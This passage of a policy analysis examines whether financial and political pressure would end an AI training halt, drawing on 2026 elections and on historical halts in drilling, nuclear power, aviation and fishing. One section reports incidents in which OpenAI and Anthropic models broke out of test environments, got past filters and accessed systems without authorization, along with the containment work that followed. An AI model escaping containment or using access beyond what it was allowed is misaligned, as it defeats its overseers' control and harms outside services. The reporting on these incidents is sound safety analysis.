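The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies often organize better than millions of citizens. When a group wins, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing. In a large group, each member gains too little to justify the effort and hopes that others will make it.

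Suppose a halt costs a company $10 billion a year, and a $100 million campaign would raise the chance of ending the halt a year early by 5 percentage points. The campaign is worth $500 million to that company, so it would pay the full $100 million even if its rivals contributed nothing. Now suppose each of 130 million households values the safety from a year of the halt at $500. Stopping the campaign would be worth $25 to each household and about $3.3 billion to all of them, but no household would pay $100 million to stop it.

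Spending on local ballot measures about data centers fits Olson's account. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an advocacy group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by roughly 100 to 1. But the companies lost almost every vote. Olson's theory is about who organizes, and citizens needed little organization once the question was on the ballot. In a small town, a few dozen residents near a proposed site can also be a small group with large stakes.

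A halt would probably be a prominent issue, which would make open repeal risky for politicians. Companies would have a better chance of influencing decisions that few voters follow, such as how an agency defines a frontier model or which experiments it exempts. If Olson is right, a halt is more likely to weaken through such decisions than to end with a vote.

He also assumes that the companies want the same thing. In 2026 Anthropic spent money to support stricter rules, while Brockman spent money to oppose them. A company that would lose money in a halt might still prefer the halt to an unrestrained race.

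### Colgan, Green and Hale: whose assets lose value

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), by the political scientists Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale, explains such splits better. It describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as coal mines, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal homes. Strict climate policy devalues the mines, and a hotter climate devalues the homes. As these values change, so do the owners' interests and political power.

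In a training halt, chipmakers, neoclouds and frontier developers would be in the mine owners' position. On the other side would be workers whom stronger models might replace, and banks, hospitals and other organizations that AI agents might hack. Some of these organizations have money and lobbyists, so their side would not depend on small contributions from millions of households.

Many of those who would lose money from a halt could also benefit from it. A programmer may fear losing her job to AI while her pension fund holds Nvidia shares. Microsoft rents out machines for training and also sells software that AI-enabled attackers could exploit. If a halt were meant to prevent human extinction, it would protect the chips' owners too.

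AI chips also lose value much faster than coal mines. If chips last five years, those in use when a halt begins would lose 60 percent of their value in the first three. Their owners would then have less to gain from restarting and less money for lobbying, so on this account, pressure would be strongest early in a halt. Support for the halt might weaken too, because a successful halt might leave voters with fewer frightening incidents to remember. Climate change differs in this respect, since warming gives coastal homeowners more reason to act each year.

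### Voters against data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers count slightly different sets. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. In every count, the industry's only clear victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for large industrial projects.

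Democrats also won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, wants an immediate moratorium on data centers.

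These voters don't necessarily support a training halt. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. The National Law Review's article lists power, water, noise and land use as the local concerns. Many of the measures cap a site's power, typically at 25 megawatts, or last for a limited period, such as 180 days. A power cap applies equally to a site used to train frontier models and one used to answer customers' questions, and it doesn't stop a company from training a stronger model at a site it already has.

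A halt would do little for people who live next to a data center, since the building would still be there and might run inference day and night. It could even raise their electricity bills, because if the owner of an idle site went bankrupt, the utility might charge other customers for the power lines it had built for the site. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer warn of this outcome if the AI boom collapses, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. Some opponents of data centers might then want the site back in use, or at least someone to pay for it.

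So far, local opposition has had little effect on the supply of compute. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. If the bans become more effective, they could ease the financial pressure during a halt by making existing sites easier to rent out. The National Law Review's article cites early market commentary that sites with power and permits are already becoming more valuable.

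The elections more directly affect what politicians fear. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue much more than pro-AI spending. A legislator who fears voters more will be less willing to end a halt in response to a fall in Nvidia's share price.

### Support for a slower pace inside the industry

Besides Altman and Musk, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call in September, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Huang opposed it. One would expect this split from their companies' financial interests, since the developers might save money if everyone slowed down, while Nvidia would mainly lose orders. But the supporters endorsed pacing and more oversight, and stopping training would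 cost them much more.

Employees can also resist the political use of their company's wealth. NDTV Profit reported that Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after massive pushback from OpenAI's staff. Frontier developers depend on a small number of researchers, so staff who supported a halt could make it hard for managers to break it. But many of those researchers also hold shares, and they might stop supporting a long halt if they stood to lose too much money.

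### What the Trump administration has said

Before the elections, the administration rejected a slowdown. Trump called the executives' warnings a hoax and said the US had to stay ahead of China. His former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would handicap newer rivals. Yet Sacks also wrote that he would support a company that voluntarily slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening.

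Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). On November 6, three days after they lost it, he declared "100%" support for AI (이, 2026, *트럼프 "초지능은 황금. 100% 지지"…민주發 AI 규제론 견제*). He has since sounded more flexible. He told CBS that he had nothing against guardrails and was willing to work with Democrats on them, provided the US did not end up far behind China, according to a Reuters report on the Bulgarian site Vesti. He did not say which measures he would accept.

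At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19 he sounded less flexible again. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* and Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) both report that he rejected anything that would control or stifle AI, which would surely include a halt. They differ on the kind of regulation he opposed. The first quotes him as opposing "robust regulation" and the second "globalist regulation", and a president who objected only to globalist rules might still sign a domestic law.

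The change since the elections therefore concerns guardrails. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let federal officials intervene if a system was causing harm, but it would not forbid training new ones. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, Congress could impose a halt only with his consent or by overriding his veto. If a halt became law anyway, he could try to weaken it through exemptions, even with little pressure from investors.

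### Could governments pay to remove the pressure?

A government could offset some of the losses from a halt, as Germany did when it compensated utilities for closing nuclear plants early. It would have to decide whether the payments should keep companies solvent or give them a reason to comply.

In the earlier formula, an owner gains T − B a day by restarting, where T is the value of a day of training and B is the value of a day of the best permitted use. If the government pays the owner P for each day it complies, that gain falls to T − B − P. If the government pays whether or not the owner complies, P cancels out and the incentive to restart doesn't change. For the $50 billion site in the earlier example, T − B was $8 million a day, so a conditional payment of about $2.9 billion a year would remove the incentive to restart, even without penalties.

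Keeping companies solvent could cost much less or much more than that, depending on whom the government helped.

| Measure | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Guarantee CoreWeave's debt | $6.6 billion a year |
| Buy Anthropic's and OpenAI's idle capacity if only the largest training runs stop | $8 billion to $19 billion a year |
| Buy their idle capacity if all research on new models stops | $80 billion to $180 billion a year |
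| Compensate shareholders for a 10 percent fall in the largest AI companies | $2.7 trillion, once |

The first estimate uses the market price of insuring CoreWeave's debt, which Horowitz put at 13.14 percent a year on about $50 billion. The price would be higher in a halt, although a guarantee would make default less likely by helping CoreWeave refinance.

The low estimates for idle capacity use the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in its first year and OpenAI's 2026 compute budget of about $50 billion. The high estimates use the later annual averages of $103 billion for Anthropic and $175 billion for OpenAI. Both assume that a halt would idle 7 percent of the two companies' compute in the narrow case and 66 percent in the strict case. The highest estimate, about $180 billion a year, is only about 0.6 percent of US GDP, and the government could recover part of it by renting out the machines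 for inference. The estimates leave out xAI, as well as Google and Meta, which can afford to wait.

The last row uses $27 trillion, the combined value of ten or fewer giant AI-related companies according to a draft House resolution (Casar, 2026). No government is likely to compensate their shareholders, so political pressure from households' lost wealth would remain even if taxpayers covered the cost of every idle data center.

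US law probably would not require the government to compensate owners for losses from a halt. The Constitution obliges the government to pay when it takes private property, but courts have been reluctant to treat a regulation as a taking if the property keeps valuable uses. Since the Supreme Court's *Penn Central* decision of 1978, they have weighed the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. An owner whose chips could still serve customers would have a weak case.

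Critics object that bailouts create moral hazard, meaning that people take bigger risks when someone else will bear the losses. Casar's resolution makes this argument about the rescues of 2008, and Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) also argues, from the right, that investors check valuations more carefully when they expect no rescue. The objection also applies to a halt. If companies expected the government to pay for every idle chip, they would sign more contracts and borrow more before the halt began, which would increase the bill.

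One reply is that a halt differs from a bad investment because the government would cause the loss. This is only partly convincing for contracts signed after September 2026, when a slowdown was already a public issue. A better reply is that payments can be designed not to reward overbuilding. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in *The Taking of Land* (1984) that landowners who expect full compensation build too much on land the government might take, but that a payment that doesn't depend on what they build avoids the problem. For AI, Congress could compensate only contracts signed before a date already past, so that nobody could increase a claim by ordering more chips. It could also make shareholders and junior lenders take losses first.

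That would answer much of the economic objection but might not win many votes. Senator Adam Schiff planned to introduce a resolution against AI bailouts after Thanksgiving, and Bernie Sanders has also ruled them out. Casar's nonbinding resolution opposes emergency lending, debt guarantees and capital injections to rescue insolvent AI companies. It would not cover buying idle capacity from a solvent company, though opponents would probably call that a bailout anyway.

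The government could also take shares in return for its money. Altman has offered it a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, and Trump has floated a stake in Nvidia. Taxpayers would then share in any recovery, but the government would own assets that lose value in a halt, giving it its own financial reason to end the halt.

Less visible aid is easier to pass. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's term "covert bailout" for aid such as looser regulation or tax relief. They apply it to a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 and to a White House request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. During a halt, companies might get more such aid while Congress refused them cash. The aid would lower their costs whether or not they complied with the halt, so it would help them survive without making them less eager to end it.

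## What happened when expensive equipment was stopped

No law has yet stopped frontier training, but OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own in 2026. Owners in other industries have had to leave expensive equipment idle for much longer, in one case for more than 30 years. Many of them sued or lobbied, with mixed success, and AI companies might do the same.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

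OpenAI paused parts of its development after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the company's first such pause for safety reasons.

On July 20 OpenAI shut down the service it used to run code during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company has not published exact dates for the pause, but it probably fell between July 20 and August 6, when most RL runs with its unreleased model Astra were tests of the new safeguards.

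On August 7 OpenAI announced that Astra might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks without human help. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold on August 18 (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). That run restarted on August 28, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

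A smaller incident on September 20 led to the second pause. While trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, a model in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for more than two hours.

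Press accounts differ on when this pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that OpenAI decided on it hours after a disclosure on September 25. But OpenAI said in a statement quoted by ANI that RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on September 20. Both accounts could be right, because OpenAI stopped the affected run first and its other work on top models later, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause may therefore have lasted less than 11 days for most of those models.

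Anthropic's pause was narrower. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. For several weeks it stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk RL environments, the settings in which a model attempts its tasks. Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some environments still awaited manual review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests.

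| Pause | What stopped | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in July and August | RL on its latest models intended for release | Probably by August 6 |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | That run only | August 28 |
| OpenAI, 11 days in September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | October 1 |
| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Mostly by August 31 |

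### Where the compute and staff went

OpenAI quickly reassigned most of the compute it took from Astra-class models. In the week after August 7, the compute it allocated to reinforcement learning (RL) on those models fell by 59.2 percent, while RL compute for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of OpenAI's RL compute and that its total RL compute fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive.

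This is OpenAI's own measurement, and it covers only one week and one kind of work. It also leaves out the sharp drop in RL after July 20, when researchers had to rebuild their workflows for the restricted system. Researchers could move to other models in August because OpenAI had restricted only Astra. A halt on all frontier training would rule out some of the work on those models.

Some resources went to safety. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work to its new, more secure environments, and its expanded monitoring also needed compute. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported a shift of resources toward safety. Customers could still use OpenAI's products during the summer pause, and smaller training runs continued.

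Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left training for safeguards work. But this effort began in April, before the July incidents, so it is weak evidence of what staff do when training stops. That spring Anthropic also froze changes to its RL environments for about a month while employees tested and repaired them. More than a tenth had problems.

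Neither company has said what its pauses cost. OpenAI wrote only that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forlini reported an estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but only for the compute used to investigate the hack. If the two-week pause had idled a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would have wasted about $190 million, or 0.4 percent of the company's $50 billion compute budget for 2026. The true share is unknown and probably fell once researchers found other work for the chips.

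### Why these pauses are a weak test

Both companies gave safety reasons for restarting. OpenAI restarted its large run in August once the new security requirements were in place. Before the October restart, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Exame reported that OpenAI considers its protections sufficient but admits that future models might find other gaps. Anthropic built software to detect escape attempts and installed it in the paused environments.

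In each case the company that wanted to resume training also decided when it was safe. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the pauses ended because the systems were safe or because waiting had become too expensive.

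The financial pressure was light in any case, because a few weeks is too short for revenue to collapse or for most loans to fall due, and chipmakers had little reason to expect fewer orders. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that neither company paused everything and that campaigners for a pause want something much broader and longer. Companies that pause voluntarily will also tend to choose pauses they can afford.

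Political pressure seems to have been light too. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cited a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra. Competitors were a bigger concern. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly diverging on how to manage safety risks while both prepared to sell shares. Anthropic said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its planned safeguards.

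The pauses are still some evidence against the claim that financial pressure always ends a pause quickly. OpenAI held back its largest run for weeks after the two-week pause ended, even though that run was presumably among its most valuable. It paused again in September and expects to have to do so in future, Condon reported.

### Deepwater drilling in 2010

The US ban on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico resembled a frontier training halt because it stopped new wells but let existing ones keep producing. Oil companies kept much of their income, as AI developers would if they could still sell existing models. Owners of drilling rigs and supply ships lost business, as chipmakers would.

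The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an 87-day oil spill. On May 28 the Interior Department ordered a six-month stop to new deepwater drilling, which idled 33 rigs. A rig of this kind cost around half a billion dollars to build, so together they were worth very roughly $15 billion to $20 billion.

The government did not compensate rig owners, so they and the oil companies had to settle who would pay the rent on the idle rigs, often several hundred thousand dollars a day. The oil company Anadarko claimed force majeure on one contract, and the rig's owner, Noble, sued. Shell and Noble agreed on a lower rate for the time the rigs were idle. BP, which had operated the failed well, set aside $100 million for rig workers who lost their jobs.

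Rig owners could also send their rigs abroad. Diamond Offshore moved one to Egypt and another to the Republic of Congo. But moving a rig takes time and requires a new customer, and most of the deepwater rigs were still in the Gulf in September. Many owners kept their crews and used the time for maintenance.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, a supplier that ran ships serving the rigs, led the court challenge, arguing that the department had acted arbitrarily. On June 22 Judge Martin Feldman agreed and blocked the ban, finding that the department had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others an immediate danger. Deepwater drilling did not resume, because the department immediately promised a new ban. It issued that ban on July 12, defining it by the type of equipment on a rig instead of the depth of the water. Suppliers to the AI industry might also win a first case and find that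 nobody wants to restart training while a second order is expected.

Political pressure against the ban was strong in Louisiana. Thousands of people protested in Lafayette in July. To get the ban lifted, Mary Landrieu, a Democratic senator from the state, blocked the confirmation of President Obama's nominee for budget director in September. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ended the ban on October 12, seven weeks before it was due to expire on November 30.

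It is hard to say how much of the ban's early end was due to Landrieu. The department had issued new safety rules on September 30, and BP had permanently sealed its well that month, so the government also had safety reasons to lift the ban. She kept up her block until November because permits were still slow. The department did not approve a well of the kind it had banned until February 28, 2011. The ban officially ended seven weeks early, but new wells were halted for nine months, three months longer than planned.

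### What the drilling ban did to jobs

In September 2010 a US government report estimated that the offshore drilling ban would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. Joseph Aldy, an economist who had advised Obama on energy, tested such predictions in *The Labor Market Effects of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014). He compared changes in employment and wages in the affected coastal counties and Louisiana parishes with changes in places that neither the spill nor the ban had affected.

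Aldy found that employment and wages rose in Louisiana's coastal parishes, including those most dependent on oil, relative to the comparison areas. Employment fell along much of Florida's Gulf Coast, which had no drilling but depended on tourists.

Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the cleanup and the ban, so the study does not show that the ban itself created jobs or did no harm. BP spent billions of dollars on the cleanup and hired local people and boats. A training halt would bring no comparable cleanup work. Still, the case is a reason to distrust forecasts that count the jobs a halt threatens but leave out how the government, companies and workers respond.

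### Japan's nuclear reactors after 2011

Japan shut down its nuclear industry without ordering every reactor to close. It had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and each had to stop for inspection about every 13 months. After the accident, reactors stopped for inspection as usual, but national and local officials would not let most of them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two ran from July 2012 to September 2013, and then the country had no nuclear power until August 2015.

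Nobody had set an end date for Japan's reactor shutdown. By early 2026, only 15 reactors had restarted under the new safety rules. Owners had permanently closed 21, including the ten at Fukushima's two plants, and the remaining 18 had been idle for more than a decade.

In 2012 Japan's industry ministry estimated that closing all 50 remaining reactors would cause the utilities ¥4.4 trillion in losses, about $55 billion at the time, and make four of them insolvent. Admitting that its idle reactors would never run again could therefore threaten a utility's survival. Many utilities kept paying to maintain and upgrade theirs.

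Replacing the lost electricity cost even more. The ministry estimated that the utilities spent an extra ¥3.6 trillion on fuel in fiscal year 2013, though a weaker yen caused part of that increase. Customers paid much of this through household electricity prices, which rose by about a quarter between 2010 and 2014. The state-owned Development Bank of Japan also put capital into two struggling utilities, and the government took control of TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plants.

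The utilities had strong support from a pro-nuclear government that took office in December 2012 and from large industrial companies that wanted cheaper electricity. Even so, the first reactor to pass the safety rules of July 2013 took another two years to restart. Residents went to court to keep reactors closed, and in 2016 a judge in Otsu ordered a running reactor at the Takahama plant to shut down.

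TEPCO waited longest for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. It estimated that each restarted reactor there would improve its finances by about ¥100 billion a year. Two reactors passed the main safety review in 2017, but the regulator banned TEPCO from operating the plant between 2021 and 2023 because of security failures. TEPCO also needed the local prefecture's consent. The first reactor restarted in January 2026, almost 14 years after it stopped.

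The national government also pushed harder for restarts after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine made imported gas more expensive, but it still worked through the safety reviews and local approvals. In the earlier formula, T − B, the gain from restarting, was large for more than a decade because an idle reactor had no other use. The people who had to approve a restart received little of that gain and would have been among the victims of another accident.

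### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's best-selling airliner, the 737 MAX, killed 346 people in all, the first in Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane on March 13, 2019, with no fixed end date. Boeing was already working on a software fix that it hoped to finish within weeks, and it expected the grounding to be short. The FAA let the plane fly again on November 18, 2020, after 20 months.

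The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX idled 387 planes in airline fleets. Boeing kept building more until it had parked about 400 that it could not deliver. At a realistic price of around $50 million each, far below the list price, all these planes together were worth about $40 billion. Boeing stopped production in January 2020 and resumed it in May.

Airlines flew older planes for longer, leased others and canceled flights. Boeing bore most of the cost because it had sold the airlines faulty planes. In January 2020 it estimated that the grounding would cost $18.6 billion, including compensation for airlines and higher production costs. Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the plane's fuselage, announced 2,800 layoffs that month.

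Boeing's access to the White House and the damage to GDP did not end this halt early. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump on March 12, 2019, and assured him that the plane was safe. Trump announced the grounding the next day, after many other countries had acted. In January 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that Boeing's troubles could take as much as half a percentage point off US growth that year. That is more than the direct loss of 0.3 percent of GDP in the earlier example of a training halt.

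Pressure on the regulator also backfired. In December 2019 FAA head Steve Dickson told Boeing that its timetable was unrealistic and that its public statements seemed designed to force the agency to act faster. Boeing fired Muilenburg less than two weeks later.

The halt ended after Boeing changed the flight-control software and the FAA approved the changes and new pilot training. The pandemic probably made the last months easier to bear, since airlines had little use for more planes. But the FAA had already held out for a year when the pandemic began.

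Boeing had its own commercial reason to accept the delay, because a third crash might have ended sales of the plane. Frontier developers also fear a disaster that customers would blame on them. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who never bought it, so the fear of losing customers would restrain a developer less than it restrained Boeing.

### Northern cod and the fishing ratchet

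Canada's ban on fishing for northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, was supposed to last two years and lasted almost 32. Fisheries minister John Crosbie announced it on July 2, 1992, when the stock had almost disappeared after decades of overfishing. The ban put about 30,000 fishers and fish-plant workers out of work.

Government scientists had warned for years that the fish stock was in trouble, and their advice for 1989 implied a catch limit of 125,000 tonnes. The government set it at 235,000 tonnes to protect jobs. Economic pressure therefore did most of its damage before the ban, by delaying it until few fish were left.

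Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters described how such pressure builds in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993). When catches or prices are good, fishing companies buy boats and build processing plants. When conditions return to normal or get worse, the industry has too much equipment and too many workers and asks the government for help. The government usually helps because many jobs are at stake. The extra boats stay, and companies buy more in the next good period.

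They called this a ratchet, after a wheel that turns in only one direction. Suppose a fishery can support 100 boats. In good years, the fleet grows to 150. When the catch falls back to normal, subsidies keep all 150 in business, so the next boom starts from 150. Each round leaves more people who would lose money if the government cut the catch.

AI spending could work the same way. If a boom produces more data centers than customers need, their owners may ask for help in a downturn, and the next boom would begin with more equipment and more people opposed to a halt. The argument implies that every year of construction makes a halt harder to start, but it is less relevant to whether a halt already under way would end early.

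Two things weaken the comparison. A fishing boat can last for decades, while the AI industry has to keep replacing its chips to hold its position. Fisheries can also avoid the ratchet. In a reply published the same year, Andrew Rosenberg and colleagues argued that good management had kept many fisheries sustainable. Hilborn himself later led a study, *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), which found that fish stocks that scientists regularly assess were increasing on average.

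### What the cod industry did while it waited

The government covered much of the cost of the cod ban. It first offered fishers C$225 a week, and some angrily tried to break into the room where Crosbie was speaking to reporters. He soon raised the maximum to C$406 a week. A later aid program for Atlantic fishing communities had a budget of C$1.9 billion and ended in 1998. These payments helped people survive without cod, but many remained dependent on the industry and hoped to return to it.

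The value of the idle boats and plants is hard to estimate because many boats were idle only part of the time. Their owners turned to snow crab and shrimp, which had become more plentiful. By the end of the 1990s, the province's total catch was worth more than before the ban. But crab and shrimp fishing employed fewer people, so boat owners recovered better than workers in cod plants, and many people left the province.

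The ban was also incomplete. The government allowed small catches near the coast in the late 1990s, closed that fishery in 2003 and allowed a limited one again from 2006. Foreign trawlers could fish for other species just outside Canadian waters. In 1995 Canada seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* in a dispute over turbot fishing.

Canada reopened the commercial fishery on June 26, 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes. The stock had grown from its low point, but the decision was also easier because scientists had revised the threshold for a critically low stock in 2023. Under the new threshold, the stock had been out of the critical range since 2016. The Canadian Press later reported on documents showing that the fisheries minister had overruled officials who advised against reopening.

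A frontier training halt could end in a similar way. A government might keep the rule that developers may train only safe models but change the test for safety. The change could be scientifically sound, as the new cod threshold may have been, but few voters could tell whether it was.

### Which features match a halt on AI training

| | Drilling, 2010 | Japan's reactors | 737 MAX | Northern cod | Frontier training |
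|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other uses for the equipment | Yes, abroad | None | Almost none | Some, for crab and shrimp | Yes, including inference |
| Compensation | Little; a BP fund for workers | Mostly higher electricity bills; some state capital | Boeing paid airlines | Government paid workers | None arranged |
| Visible accident | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a gradual collapse | Hacking incidents, no disaster |
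| Clear test for restarting | Partly, new safety rules | Yes, from 2013, plus local consent | Yes, FAA approval of the repairs | Unclear for years, later revised | None agreed |
| Foreign competitors | Other oil regions | Few for electricity | Airbus | Other cod exporters | Strong, especially China |

AI most resembles the drilling and cod cases in how far the stopped equipment can be put to other uses. AI chips are easier to move to other work than a rig or a fishing boat, as OpenAI's experience in August suggests, and that should reduce the owners' losses. It might do little for suppliers, and a supplier challenged the 2010 drilling halt in court.

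Boeing and the Japanese utilities had clear tests to meet before restarting. Boeing could spend its money on repairs that the FAA would check, and the utilities could build higher sea walls and backup power systems. These tests gave owners something more useful to do than lobby, and gave officials a reason to refuse them. No comparable test exists for training a stronger model. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to develop AI that fully improves itself while keeping it aligned. Without an agreed test, nobody could prove whether resuming training was safe, so a halt might continue for years or end quickly.

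Like Canada's ban on cod fishing, a precautionary halt on AI would not follow a disaster. In the other three cases, an accident had killed people or forced them from their homes, and officials who allowed a restart risked being blamed for the next one. Canada's ban lasted anyway, but the cod really had gone, and boats that went out would have caught little. By contrast, a company that broke a training halt could expect to get a better model.

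These cases are probably most misleading about foreign competition. Airbus gained from the grounding of the 737 MAX, but its planes were already flying, and no American official thought the country would be less safe if Boeing fell behind. Many officials in Washington do fear that the US would be less safe if it fell behind China in AI. Regulators abroad also grounded the 737 MAX, and Chinese airlines did not resume flying it until 2023, so the US gave up little by keeping the plane on the ground. The US government would see much more to lose in halting frontier training alone.

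Chips also age faster than the equipment in the four cases. A 20-month halt uses up about 7 percent of the life of an airliner that lasts 25 years, but a third of the life of a chip that lasts five. Pressure from chip owners would therefore probably be strongest early on.

These cases can show how a halt might end, but they can't be used to estimate the probability that it ends early. Only the drilling ban and the cod ban had planned end dates. The drilling ban officially ended early, and the cod ban lasted about 16 times as long as planned. Even if the four cases were a random sample and one counted as an early end, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of early endings would run from about 1 to 81 percent.

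A list of well-known halts probably makes halts look more durable than they usually are. People are more likely to remember halts that followed famous disasters or lasted for decades than ones that officials dropped after a week of complaints, or never ordered because the equipment was too expensive to stop.

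## Would moving the compute to inference relieve the pressure?

The owner of an idle AI chip can use it to run an existing model for paying customers, whereas a Japanese utility could do little with an idle reactor except maintain it. Those earnings would probably make up most of B, the value of the best use that a halt permits. The closer B comes to T, the value of training, the less an owner gains by restarting training. How close it comes depends on how well training machines handle inference and on how far prices fall when every developer offers more inference at once.

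### Which training machines can serve customers

Most leading AI chips can both train and run models. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic trains and runs Claude on a shared pool of chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, with AMD chips due to be added in 2027.

But training and inference strain a chip differently. To answer a request, a chip processes the whole prompt and then writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading the model from memory again for each token. A model made of 70 billion numbers of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so each pass through the model takes about 21 milliseconds, and a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second. If 100 users share the chip, each pass can produce a token for all of them, and total output rises to nearly 5,000 tokens a second. Memory speed often limits inference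 more than calculating speed does, so some of a converted training chip's calculating power may go unused.

Inference would also leave much of a training cluster's network unused. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* describes a buyer who wanted 16 servers, each with eight H200 chips and eight very fast network cards, to train a model with 300 billion parameters. Training requires all 128 chips to exchange results constantly. But each server has more than 1,100 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to hold three copies of the finished model at one byte per parameter. All 16 servers could therefore answer customers separately, with little need for the network between them, so the buyer would have overpaid for that network.

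A data center's distance from its users hardly affects a chatbot, because a signal takes about 30 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back, while the chatbot needs several seconds to finish its answer. Distance matters more for live speech. Customers also need the service to stay up. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power failure, so a developer can build a training site with less backup power than customers would accept.

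Contracts can be a bigger obstacle than hardware. If a tenant leaves a neocloud, a company that specializes in renting out AI compute, the neocloud still has the chips but has no right to run Claude or GPT on them. Neoclouds typically serve only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025). Margins in that business have been thin. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), companies serving two of Meta's open-weight models in 2024 seemed to charge less than twice what it cost to rent the chips. A developer that keeps its lease can serve its own models, so the same chips are worth more to it than to the neocloud.

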